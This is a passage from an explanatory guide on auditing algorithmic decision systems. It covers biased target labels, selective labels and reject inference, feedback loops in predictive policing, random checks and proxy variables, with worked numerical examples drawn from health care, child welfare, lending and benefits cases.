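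The figure of 46.5 percent shows how large the disparity was, and a hospital should not expect that result from a better model. The simulation did not replace the target or train a model. It counted chronic conditions as the measure of need, using the conditions patients actually had, which no model would know in advance. It also only replaced White patients with Black ones, although there must have been sick White patients below the threshold too. People often misread these figures. For example, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the rise to 46.5 percent.

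The researchers did train new models, in a separate experiment. They built three in the same way, without race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Black patients among the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1 percent | 16.5 percent | 10.5 percent |
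| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0 percent | 14.2 percent | 13.0 percent |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 percent | 12.1 percent | 14.8 percent |

Any of the three targets might have seemed reasonable, and the models were similarly good at finding costly or sick patients. But the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they hardly corrected the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. The researchers say doctors undid a small part of the bias, though by their own test the difference could easily be due to chance.

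The researchers contacted the model's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build such improvements into a later version.

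Some of the same researchers later looked for label bias elsewhere. In the 2021 playbook, they call it the most common kind of bias they have found in their work with dozens of organisations. Those organisations are not a random sample, but they include hospitals, insurers, technology companies and regulators.

### The most predictable of five targets

Developers have a reason to prefer a poor target if it is easier to predict. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they choose targets. Several had a fixed minimum for accuracy, in one case an AUC of 0.7, but were more flexible about whether the target measured the right thing. One who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease. When that proved hard, the data scientist switched to kidney function, although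 some of the inputs were kidney markers closely related to the new target's definition. The project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have worried more about this if the model were going to be used in a clinic.

A sample of fifteen people from the researchers' own networks can't show how common such choices are. But accuracy is likely to prevail over validity when people discuss the two in a meeting because, unlike a judgment about validity, it can be reported as a single number.

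A national child-welfare system in Latin America involved this kind of choice on a much larger scale. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of the system that the authors' organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never published it, and the authors still withhold the country's name. Their account is valuable because published audits of such systems are very rare, although outsiders cannot check it.

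The system covers 3.9 million children. Its model uses 280 variables about the child, parents, siblings, household and surroundings. The data come from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's files. Every month, local childhood offices in pilot municipalities receive a list of children to prioritise, with alerts for those at the 95th percentile of estimated risk.

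The government described the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, and the system was supposed to find children whose rights were in danger. No database records such danger, so the developers considered five substitute targets and chose entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. According to the auditors, they chose it because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to a violation of rights.

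Many children suffer serious harm but are never separated from their families, so they lack the record the model is trained to predict. The programme may have no room, a judge may decide against separation, or the agency may never hear of them. The model gives high scores to children who resemble the agency's past cases, so those the agency has always overlooked are likely to get low scores.

The auditors also found large differences in who received high-risk predictions:

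- **Age.** The rate for children aged 14 to 17 was 1.8 times that of the comparison group, against 0.77 times for those aged three or under.
- **Citizenship.** Citizens received high-risk predictions at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so the databases probably miss much of what happens to them.
- **Indigenous status.** The rate for non-indigenous children was 0.78 times that for indigenous children. The developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, which did not prevent the difference but made it harder to monitor.
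- **Family.** Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. Scores also rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, and the auditors concluded that the model worked in practice as a detector of poverty.

The model had 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Having information about the mother doubled the probability of a high-risk prediction, while having information about the father was associated with a much lower probability.

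The scores may be right despite these ratios, because teenagers, or children in poor families, may really be in more danger. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report no independent measure of harm, so they could not compare groups at equal scores as the hospital researchers did. The difference by citizenship is the most worrying, because there is a clear reason to think the records miss children who need help.

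The developers excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information from both training and testing, but the system scores them every month. The tests therefore didn't measure the model's accuracy for these children. The ratio for ages 14 to 17 was presumably calculated from the 14- and 15-year-olds only. The model also gave heavy weight to some very rare inputs, such as substance abuse by the mother, which the training data recorded for 0.3 percent of children. The auditors advised removing these inputs and handling such cases through explicit rules, with places reserved for them.

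They also recommended telling every user what the model actually predicts, and recording indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation. They do not know whether the government adopted any of these recommendations. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to identify who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the target represented the goal. If the developers had been required to publish those answers, they would have had to defend choosing the most predictable of the five targets.

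### Why a high AUC misleads for rare outcomes

The developers reported an AUC of 0.94 for the child-welfare model. At the alert threshold, however, its detection rate was 73 percent, so it missed about one in four children who were separated from their families. A caseworker who hears that a model is "94 percent accurate" may feel safe ignoring a child without an alert. The auditors recommended giving users the detection rate instead.

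The two figures are consistent. If scores were normally distributed with the same spread among separated children and among all other children, a model with an AUC of 0.94 that flagged 5 percent of children would detect about 70 percent of the separations. An AUC averages over every possible threshold, and most thresholds would flag far more children than any office could visit.

The detection rate also doesn't show how many alerts are wrong. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated from their families. The following table is an illustration, not a result of the audit. It applies that base rate to 100,000 children and assumes that the system flags exactly 5 percent of them and detects 73 percent of separations.

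| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only 219 of the 5,000 flagged children, or about 4 in 100, have the outcome. The false discovery rate is therefore about 96 percent, even though the false positive rate is under 5 percent. If the base rate were 30 percent and the detection and false positive rates stayed the same, about 87 in 100 flags would be right. The AUC could be 0.94 in both cases because it does not depend on the base rate.

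Much of the problem comes from the threshold. Even a perfect model would be right about only 6 in 100 flagged children, because the threshold flags 5,000 children and only 300 have the outcome. The scores are still informative. In this example, a flagged child is about 50 times as likely to be separated as an unflagged one. That may be good enough for deciding which families to offer support, but it would be a terrible basis for removing children from their homes.

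The table also uses separation as a proxy for serious harm. Some of the 4,781 children who were flagged but not separated may be suffering serious harm, in which case flagging them was correct. Some of the 94,919 who were neither flagged nor separated may be suffering it too, and the model missed them. Counting the harmed children in either group would require a better measure of harm.

AUC can also stay the same while the predicted probabilities go wrong. Lenders usually train their models on past defaults as a proxy for creditworthiness. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016, when the default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities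 did not match the new default rate. Shifting all the predictions by one constant removed most of the error. The data were not enough to show whether the economy, lending policy or something else had caused the change. A lender that checked only the AUC would have missed the error and might have charged borrowers the wrong interest rates.

### When no good measure exists

The check requires at least one trustworthy measure of the construct. The hospital researchers had blood tests and diagnoses, but a benefits office or a child protection agency may have no comparable data.

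One option is to compare groups on several imperfect measures. The playbook advises this even for health, because blood pressure readings also exist only for patients who come to the clinic. Agreement among the measures makes a result more believable if their weaknesses differ, but means little if they share a weakness. Mhasawade and colleagues note that it is unclear how to identify a biased target when every available measure might be biased.

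They also show that a reviewer learns more from finding a gap between groups than from finding none. When a measure follows from the construct and is unbiased, a gap in the measure implies a gap in the construct. But random error can hide a real gap. In their simulation, the noisier of two unbiased measures showed the smaller gap.

Developers can also combine several records into one target, as the maker of the health-cost model did, but the combination can become a new construct with its own problems. One data scientist in the interview study defined "academic work ethic" as students' school grades minus the grades their test scores predicted. Students with low values were more willing to copy homework and more likely to leave college. The measure clearly reflected something about the students, but a student who was ill or had a night job might also get lower grades than their test scores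 predicted.

If a good measure exists but is too expensive to use on everyone, the organisation can apply it to a sample. Another data scientist in that study wanted to know whether changes to an online learning platform were helping weak readers. Only a few schools had proper reading tests, so the team used pupils' behaviour in an early lesson as its routine measure and checked that against the available test scores. The playbook describes an organisation that wanted to find people with uncontrolled diabetes. It trained a model on patients who had taken a blood-sugar test, used the model to score those who had not, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest scores.

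The benefits office could have its best investigators re-examine a random sample of files with scores close to 0.08. If the real rates are 10 percent for tenants and 16 percent for homeowners, 200 files from each group would give a difference of six percentage points with a standard error of about 3.4, which could still be chance. With 400 files from each group, the standard error falls to about 2.4 and the difference is fairly clear. This check works much less well for rare outcomes. A random sample of 1,000 children would contain about three who were later separated from their families, so an agency would have to concentrate its sample on children with high scores and would learn little about the rest.

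An organisation that cannot collect new data may still know something about how its records are produced. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, build such knowledge into the model. In their example, a survey records who has been diagnosed with diabetes, but the aim is to predict who has the disease. They treat the severity of the disease as a hidden number. People have diabetes if this number is above zero, but they are diagnosed only if it exceeds a higher threshold. That threshold is higher for people without insurance, who tend to be diagnosed only once their symptoms are worse. Public health research on the prevalence of diabetes helps to set the thresholds, and the model can then estimate the disease instead of the diagnosis.

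The result is only as good as the assumptions, but anyone can examine and dispute them. When little is known, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. The benefits office might be confident that investigators find 80 percent of tenants' wrong payments but know only that they find between 40 and 70 percent of homeowners'. A homeowner with a score of 0.08 would then have a real risk of between 11 and 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for a tenant with the same score. The model therefore understates homeowners' risk more than tenants' throughout this range. If the range for homeowners extended to 80 percent, the office could not tell whether the scores were biased. Correcting the scores raises a legal difficulty when the groups are defined by a protected trait, because the correction treats people differently based on that trait. Mikhaeil and colleagues leave that question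 open.

When none of this is enough, the playbook advises suspending the model until someone finds a better target, or no longer using it. Only one of the fifteen data scientists described abandoning a project over a flaw like this. That team wanted to find patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, and its model predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, and the team could find no way to make the results represent the other patients.

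## Checking whose outcomes the records leave out, and how the gap feeds on itself

Many organisations have the same problem as the team that had coeliac test results only for patients a doctor had chosen to test. A lender learns whether people repay only if it approved their loans, and a fraud office finds fraud only in the files it opens. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge released them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with this problem, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

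Selective labels differ from label bias in that some people's outcomes are missing rather than recorded wrongly. A missing outcome easily becomes a false one if a database stores a zero instead of a blank. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) defines recorded pretrial misconduct as zero for every jailed defendant, because someone in jail cannot miss a court date. The paper corrects for this, but a developer who trained a model on those zeros without correcting for them would teach it that the defendants who worried judges most were the safest. A reviewer should therefore begin by counting how many outcomes somebody observed, and how many are blanks or zeros because nobody did.

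The organisation wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome for a person with recorded characteristics X. Its records show only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among people with those characteristics for whom someone made the decision that reveals the outcome (D = 1). Testing has the same weakness as training. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

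### What the records can establish on their own

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The default rate among approved applicants is 5 percent, but nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. If none of them had, the default rate for all 1,000 applicants would be 3 percent. If all of them had, there would be 430 defaults, and the rate would be 43 percent. The lender cannot narrow that range from its records without a further assumption.

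The range for a model's performance can be even wider. Suppose a new model would reject 100 of the 600 approved applicants, including 15 of the 30 who defaulted, and 350 of the 400 whom the lender turned away. Its detection rate, the share of defaulters it rejects, is 50 percent on the approved loans (15 / 30). Among all 1,000 applicants, the rate could be as low as 19 percent (15 / 80), if the 50 turned-away applicants whom the model would approve would all default and the other 350 would all repay. If instead the 350 would all default and the 50 would all repay, it would be 96 percent (365 / 380). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically distorts estimates of both accuracy and fairness for the whole pool.

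Even a rough assumption narrows the range of possible default rates a good deal. If the lender is confident that rejected applicants would default at least as often as approved ones, but no more than four times as often, then between 20 and 80 of the 400 would default. The rate for all applicants would then be between 5 and 11 percent. The factor of four is a guess, but a reviewer can see and dispute it.

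An analyst has to assume more to get a single figure instead of a range. For this, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies how accurate and fair a model could be at best, requires that the recorded data account for who was selected, apart from chance, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

### Inferring outcomes for the rejected

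Lenders have tried for decades to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. In the simplest version, the lender trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, labels those with a high predicted risk as defaulters, and retrains the model on everyone. This assumes that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded data would repay equally often, which is plausible if a formula made every decision from those data, but doubtful if loan officers also rejected people for reasons not in the file, such as a court judgment over an old debt.

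Other methods also rest on assumptions. An analyst can give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones, which again assumes that the file contains everything that matters. In "parcelling", the analyst decides how much riskier rejected applicants are than approved ones within each score band, and the accuracy of the result depends on that decision. Methods based on the economist James Heckman's work model approval and repayment together. They allow for factors missing from the file, but they make assumptions about how those factors are distributed.

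It is hard to tell which method works because the outcomes needed to test them are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a rare dataset that includes such outcomes. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. In this group, 66 percent of borrowers fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

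The researchers trained models on the ordinary records and tested them on the random group. A model trained without the rejected applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter, a common shortcut, reduced it to 0.668. The researchers' own method, which takes a lot of work, labels only the rejected applicants whose outcome seems clearest. It raised the AUC modestly, from 0.798 to 0.817.

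Filling in outcomes improved the testing much more. When the researchers estimated AUC from accepted borrowers alone, they were typically off by 0.12. When they also assigned outcomes to the rejected applicants at random, using an existing model's scores as the probabilities, and repeated this many times, the typical error fell to 0.01. However, Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which fits the method's assumption that the applicant's file explains the decision. In simulations where staff overrode more than about a fifth of decisions for unrecorded reasons, a Heckman model predicted better than the researchers' method. All of these approaches require the lender to keep data on people it refused to serve, who may reasonably object.

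Where experts nearly always make the same decision, there may be no comparable approved cases to learn from. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) suggest inferring the missing outcomes from the experts' decisions. They used 83,311 referrals to the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county knew whether a child was removed from home within two years only if a call worker had sent the referral for investigation. Where the estimated chance of an investigation was below 5 percent, the researchers recorded the outcome as "no removal".

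With the county's real outcomes, this made little difference, partly because workers dismissed few referrals with such confidence. The researchers also built an artificial version in which confident dismissals were common and always correct. In that version, a model trained only on investigated referrals did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated referrals did not reveal the problem. The method depends on the experts agreeing because they are right. If they share a prejudice, the model will learn it as fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues left that case to later work.

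### Comparing strict and lenient officials

Officials who handle similar cases often differ in how strict they are, and comparing their results can help estimate outcomes for the people whom most of them reject. Suppose the lender assigns applications to its loan officers at random. One officer approves 60 percent of applications, and 5 percent of those borrowers default. A second approves 70 percent, and 6 percent default. A third approves 80 percent, and 7 percent default. If the trend stays linear, 9 percent of borrowers would default under an officer who approved everyone.

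Even without the straight line, the most lenient officer's results narrow the possible range for the overall default rate from between 3 and 43 percent to between 5.6 and 25.6 percent, ignoring sampling error. Defaults among the applicants that officer approved come to 5.6 percent of all the applications the officer handled, and only 20 percent of the outcomes are missing.

This remedy requires that the officers get similar applicants and treat the ones they approve alike. If the lenient officer charged higher interest, the extra defaults might come from the interest rate. The extrapolation can also go wrong if the people whom every officer rejects are far riskier than the rest.

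Arnold and colleagues studied 595,186 New York City cases using differences in leniency among the 268 bail judges assigned to them. They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if judges released everyone. At the city's actual release rate of 73 percent, a model that did not use race recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler calculation using only released defendants gave a gap 1.2 points smaller. Selective labels therefore distorted the result little in this case, perhaps because judges had released most people, but the Spanish loans show that the distortion can be large.

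### Deciding a few cases without the model

The most direct remedy is to choose a small share of cases at random and find out what happens. For example, a lender can approve some applicants regardless of their score, or a benefits office can examine some claims that its model did not flag. This avoids having to make assumptions about unrecorded reasons behind past decisions. But it works only if the selection is truly random, staff examine these cases as thoroughly as any others, and there are enough of them.

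The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers in addition to those its models select. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used random audits from 2010 to 2014 to show that the share of people who misreported their tax by more than $200 rose fairly steadily with income. Yet the IRS often audited people on low and middle incomes at least as much as high earners. Its ordinary audit records could not have revealed this mismatch, because they cover only taxpayers it already suspected.

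In the benefits office's example, 3.7 percent of unflagged claims (32 of 860) had a wrong payment. If the office examined 400 unflagged claims, chosen at random over several months, it would expect to find about 15 wrong payments. Allowing for chance, it could then estimate that between about 2 and 5.6 percent of unflagged claims had a wrong payment. This would put the model's detection rate, for which the office previously had no estimate, between 50 and 75 percent.

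### How the gap grows

The number of missing outcomes can grow once an organisation acts on a model and retrains it on the results. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes loops in which decisions determine which records exist from loops in which decisions change the outcome itself, as when a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default. This section covers only the first kind.

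Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. District A has 60 crime records and district B has 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. Each day the police send their one patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol finds five crimes wherever it goes.

| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| After 20 days | 160 | 40 | 80 percent |
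| After 100 days | 560 | 40 | 93 percent |

The patrol never visits B, so B's records never increase. The model will pass every test against each day's new records, because it predicts crime in A and the only new records come from A.

Crimes that residents report would slow this down and make the error smaller, but would not remove it. If people in each district also report five crimes a day, wherever the patrol is, A gains ten records a day and B gains five. After 20 days the totals are 260 and 140, so A's share is 65 percent, and it will keep rising toward two thirds.

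### The urn model and its correction

Real police departments do not send every patrol to the district with the most records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less extreme rule, in which a district with 60 percent of the records has a 60 percent chance of getting a patrol. The paper models this rule as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

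When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on luck and the starting numbers, so the police could patrol forever without learning that the rates are equal. With 60 red balls and 40 others at the start, the share usually settles between 50 and 70 percent.

When the rates differ, the result is more extreme. If a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, though a sensible allocation would give A nearly half. When each district has half the balls, the next ball added will be A's with probability 10 / 21, or 47.6 percent, which is less than A's current share. A's chance of getting the next ball is also below its share at any other mixture, so its share drifts down towards zero.

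"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If the urn followed its average path from 50 balls of each colour, it would need over a trillion balls before B's share reached 90 percent. The loop is much faster when a system stops using old records, as commercial ones do, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of vanishing each day. In one comparison, the busier of two districts should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was receiving practically all of them.

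Ensign and colleagues also added reported crimes to the model, with the same weight as discovered ones. If the true rates are 10 and 20 percent, the district with the lower rate has a third of the crime but ends up with 27 percent of the patrols. This result is optimistic because it assumes residents of both districts report crime equally reliably.

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard a larger share of the records from places that police visit more often. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and over 20 days A gets 18 patrols and 90 new records, while B gets two patrols and ten new records. Police had a 90 percent chance of going to A and a 10 percent chance of going to B, so the analyst randomly discards 90 percent of A's new records and 10 percent of B's, leaving nine in each. Ensign and colleagues note that this is a version of Horvitz-Thompson estimation, a standard method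 in survey statistics that divides each count by the chance of observing it. That method gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 / 0.1 = 100 for B without discarding any data. When they filtered the inputs of PredPol, a widely sold policing system, in this way, its simulated predictions fluctuated widely around the true rates.

However, neither version works if police never visit B. The chance of a patrol is then zero and there are no new records to weight, so the calculation becomes 0 / 0, which is undefined. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same objection to weighting in other fields. For example, a defendant arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release, so an analyst may have no released defendants of this kind to give extra weight. Very small chances are nearly as bad. If police go to a district one day in a hundred, each record there counts a hundred times, and a single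 unusual evening can change the estimate.

The police in the first example could solve this by tossing a coin on one day in five to decide where to go. The chance of a patrol in B would rise from zero to 10 percent, and on average they would get the 90 and 10 new records that the weighting turns into equal estimates. They would still need to apply the weights, because the raw totals would be 150 and 50.

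### From the Oakland simulation to field evidence

*To Predict and Serve?*, a 2016 article by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac, made this loop famous. They wanted to compare police records of drug crime in Oakland with the crime itself, which nobody records. So they built a synthetic population that matched the city's census figures. They then used a national health survey to estimate, from each synthetic person's age, sex, race and income, the chance that the person had used drugs in the past month.

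By these estimates, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but in 2010 two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see which places it would have picked for extra patrols on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

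In this first result, the algorithm only followed the existing records, so there was no feedback loop. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of recorded crimes in a targeted place by 20 percent, and they added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's predictions then steadily concentrated more crime in the places where it had already sent the police.

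These results call for caution because the 20 percent is an assumption and, as Lum and Isaac acknowledge, a national survey cannot reveal a local drug market. People who use drugs at home are not the same as people who sell them on a corner. Drug crime is also an unfavourable case, because police mostly discover it themselves, whereas victims report many burglaries and assaults. But victims' reports have gaps too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which a model trained on these reports predicted fewer hotspots in districts where people rarely report crime, regardless of how much crime occurred there.

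Another objection is that police without an algorithm may do no better. A randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. This is the best field evidence Semsar and colleagues cite on the question, but the trial did not measure where patrols would concentrate after long use. Analysts also often rely on the same police records, in which case both methods could be equally skewed.

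Semsar and colleagues used simulations of Baltimore to compare PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that maps where recent crimes were densest. Police there began using predictive tools in about 2018 and, according to the researchers, did not evaluate the tools' likely long-term effects in the city. The researchers simulated 300 days of patrols in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. After each day, they added the crimes that officers had detected to the training data.

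Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's patrols detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings, and in five PredPol had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. In some settings the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The authors warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. Their figures are mixed, though. In five settings the racial gap in police shares changed fastest under a hot spots map based on the past month.

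Because the Baltimore simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, it can show how a gap grows from a given starting point but not how inaccurate the records already were. The evidence as a whole supports testing for a feedback loop in each city and for each type of crime, rather than assuming that every predictive system develops a runaway loop or that the loop always harms the same group.

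### Steps before launch

A reviewer can find most loops by drawing the path from a decision to the next training record. At the benefits office, a high score leads to an investigation, and its finding goes into the file for retraining. A low score leads only to payment, so no finding is recorded. The reviewer marks each point where a person can drop out of the data and checks whether software will later treat the missing finding as "no overpayment". The drawing should also include people who never apply, because no later correction will reach them.

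The office should then store, with every outcome, why someone examined the case and how likely the case was to be examined. The reason might be a high score, a neighbour's tip or a random check. Without this information, nobody can apply Ensign and colleagues' correction later.

Next the developers simulate several rounds of retraining. They might start from the office's existing files and assume that tenants and homeowners have the same true rate of wrong payments. In each round, they let the model choose whom to investigate, add only what investigators would find, and retrain the model. If tenants' share of the investigations keeps rising over ten rounds, the design has a feedback loop. The developers should repeat the simulation with different true rates and different chances that investigators find an error, and run the office's present procedure through it for comparison.

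They should also check whether an ordinary test, run only on the recorded outcomes, would give a misleading result. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model on each new batch of approved loans. The model appeared to let through about 1 percent bad borrowers when judged on those loans, but the figure was 21 percent among new applicants.

Finally, before launch, the office sets aside a share of its investigations for random checks, because once the model is running there will always be a more promising case. It should keep the results of these checks separate for testing the model, and weight them if it also uses them for training.

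### What random checks cost the people checked

About 385 of the 400 people in the benefits office's random sample would have to go through an investigation despite having done nothing wrong and given no cause for suspicion. Black, Elzayn and colleagues note that tax audits can be stressful and expensive, and that people on low incomes may be waiting for a refund to pay the rent.

Skipping random checks also harms the people whom the model keeps selecting. If the office never looks elsewhere, tenants may face investigation year after year because of a pattern in old files, and nobody will be able to show that the pattern is wrong. A lottery at least spreads the burden, and being picked is not a sign of suspicion. These are good reasons for some random checks, but the office still has to make them as light as it can. It can start with documents it already holds, keep paying benefits during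 the check, tell people that the selection was random and exempt anyone it has recently checked. It can also check a larger share of people where the results matter most, such as just below the threshold, provided everyone keeps some chance of selection.

Random approval can hurt people too, though it looks kinder than random investigation. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved borrowers fell seriously behind on their loans, compared with the roughly 770 expected at the rate among its ordinary customers. A lender could limit this harm by making the random loans small and excluding applicants who clearly cannot afford them, but it would then learn nothing about the people it excludes.

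Some decisions should not be made at random for any share of cases. A court should not jail people by lottery to improve its data, and releasing defendants at random could put others in danger. Courts can still compare strict and lenient judges, as Arnold and colleagues did. Where that is impossible, evaluators can honestly report only a range for the model's performance. If the range is too wide to show whether the model works, the organisation has no good basis for launching it.

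## Finding variables that stand in for protected traits

Once a reviewer knows what the model predicts and whose outcomes the developers trained it on, the reviewer examines the inputs next. Deleting a protected trait from them does not remove its influence if other inputs carry the same information.

Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 applicants from an ethnic minority and 1,000 from the majority. Its model doesn't use ethnicity as an input, but it does use whether an applicant lives in district X. The model flags 30 percent of applicants in X and 10 percent of those elsewhere, whatever their ethnicity.

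| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Live in X | 600 | 200 |
| Flagged in X | 180 | 60 |
| Live elsewhere | 400 | 800 |
| Flagged elsewhere | 40 | 80 |
| Flagged in total | 220 (22 percent) | 140 (14 percent) |

District is a proxy variable for ethnicity in this example. Of the 800 applicants in district X, 600 belong to the minority, so anyone who knows only that an applicant lives there can be 75 percent sure that the applicant belongs to the minority.

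A model can come to rely on proxies for a protected trait without any developer intending it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) credits a 2016 article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst with the standard explanation that training favours any input that helps predict the recorded outcome, and that such proxies often help.

### Predicting the trait from the inputs

The reviewer can start by training a second model, used only for the review, to predict ethnicity from the first model's inputs. With district as the only input, it would predict "minority" for everyone in X and "majority" for everyone else. These predictions would be correct for 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants, or 70 percent, compared with about half for a coin toss.

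This test can reveal proxies that people would miss if they checked each input separately. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs are each true of 60 percent of the minority and 40 percent of the majority, and are unrelated to one another within each group. If the data contain equal numbers from both groups, an applicant is 60 percent likely to belong to the minority given a "yes" on any one input alone, and 77 percent likely given a "yes" on all three.

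US lenders have checked their inputs for decades because credit law forbids discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders do this. Staff usually go through the variables one by one, asking whether each has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and how strongly it correlates with a protected trait. Some lenders keep a green list of variables they may use, a yellow list of those they must examine further and a red list of those they must leave out. A review of single variables would probably pass all three of the weak inputs above.

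Even if some inputs predict ethnicity almost perfectly, the model might give them no weight. The reviewer should therefore also try to predict ethnicity from the model's output. In the example, 220 of the 360 flagged applicants, or 61 percent, belong to the minority, compared with half of all applicants. This confirms that the flags carry information about ethnicity, but it doesn't show which input is responsible.

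### Removing an input

Developers can look for the input responsible by removing one input at a time, retraining the model, and checking how the gap between groups and the accuracy change. If the gap shrinks and accuracy hardly changes, there is little reason to keep the input. If both fall sharply, someone has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the larger gap.

The hardest result to interpret is no change, because the input may not matter or another input may have taken its place. If the benefits office's file contains both the district and the name of the nearest job centre, removing only one could leave the rates at 22 and 14 percent. Reviewers can reduce this problem by removing related inputs together, but they first have to recognise which inputs are related.

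Most of the lenders' staff who spoke to Black and colleagues named this "drop-one" analysis as their main way of reducing disparities, though several thought it no longer worked for complex models. The analysis also helps less when a disparity doesn't come from a proxy. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites mortgage research in which switching from a traditional model to machine learning widened disparities between racial and ethnic groups. The researchers attributed this mainly to the new model's flexibility in finding patterns, rather than to inputs that resembled a protected trait.

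### Changing an input and rescoring

A reviewer who can run the model can test a variable without changing the model. The reviewer scores an applicant, changes only the applicant's district, and scores the applicant again. Any difference between the two scores comes from the model's use of the district. Unlike the comparison of group averages, this test identifies the individual decisions that depended on the district.

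In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) developed a tool of this kind for software that ranks job applicants. It replaces the suspect inputs with values typical of the advantaged group and marks every decision that changes. In a test on census data, reviewing 5 percent of decisions was enough to find 55 percent of the people whose rejection depended on those inputs, compared with 6 percent when cases were chosen by group membership.

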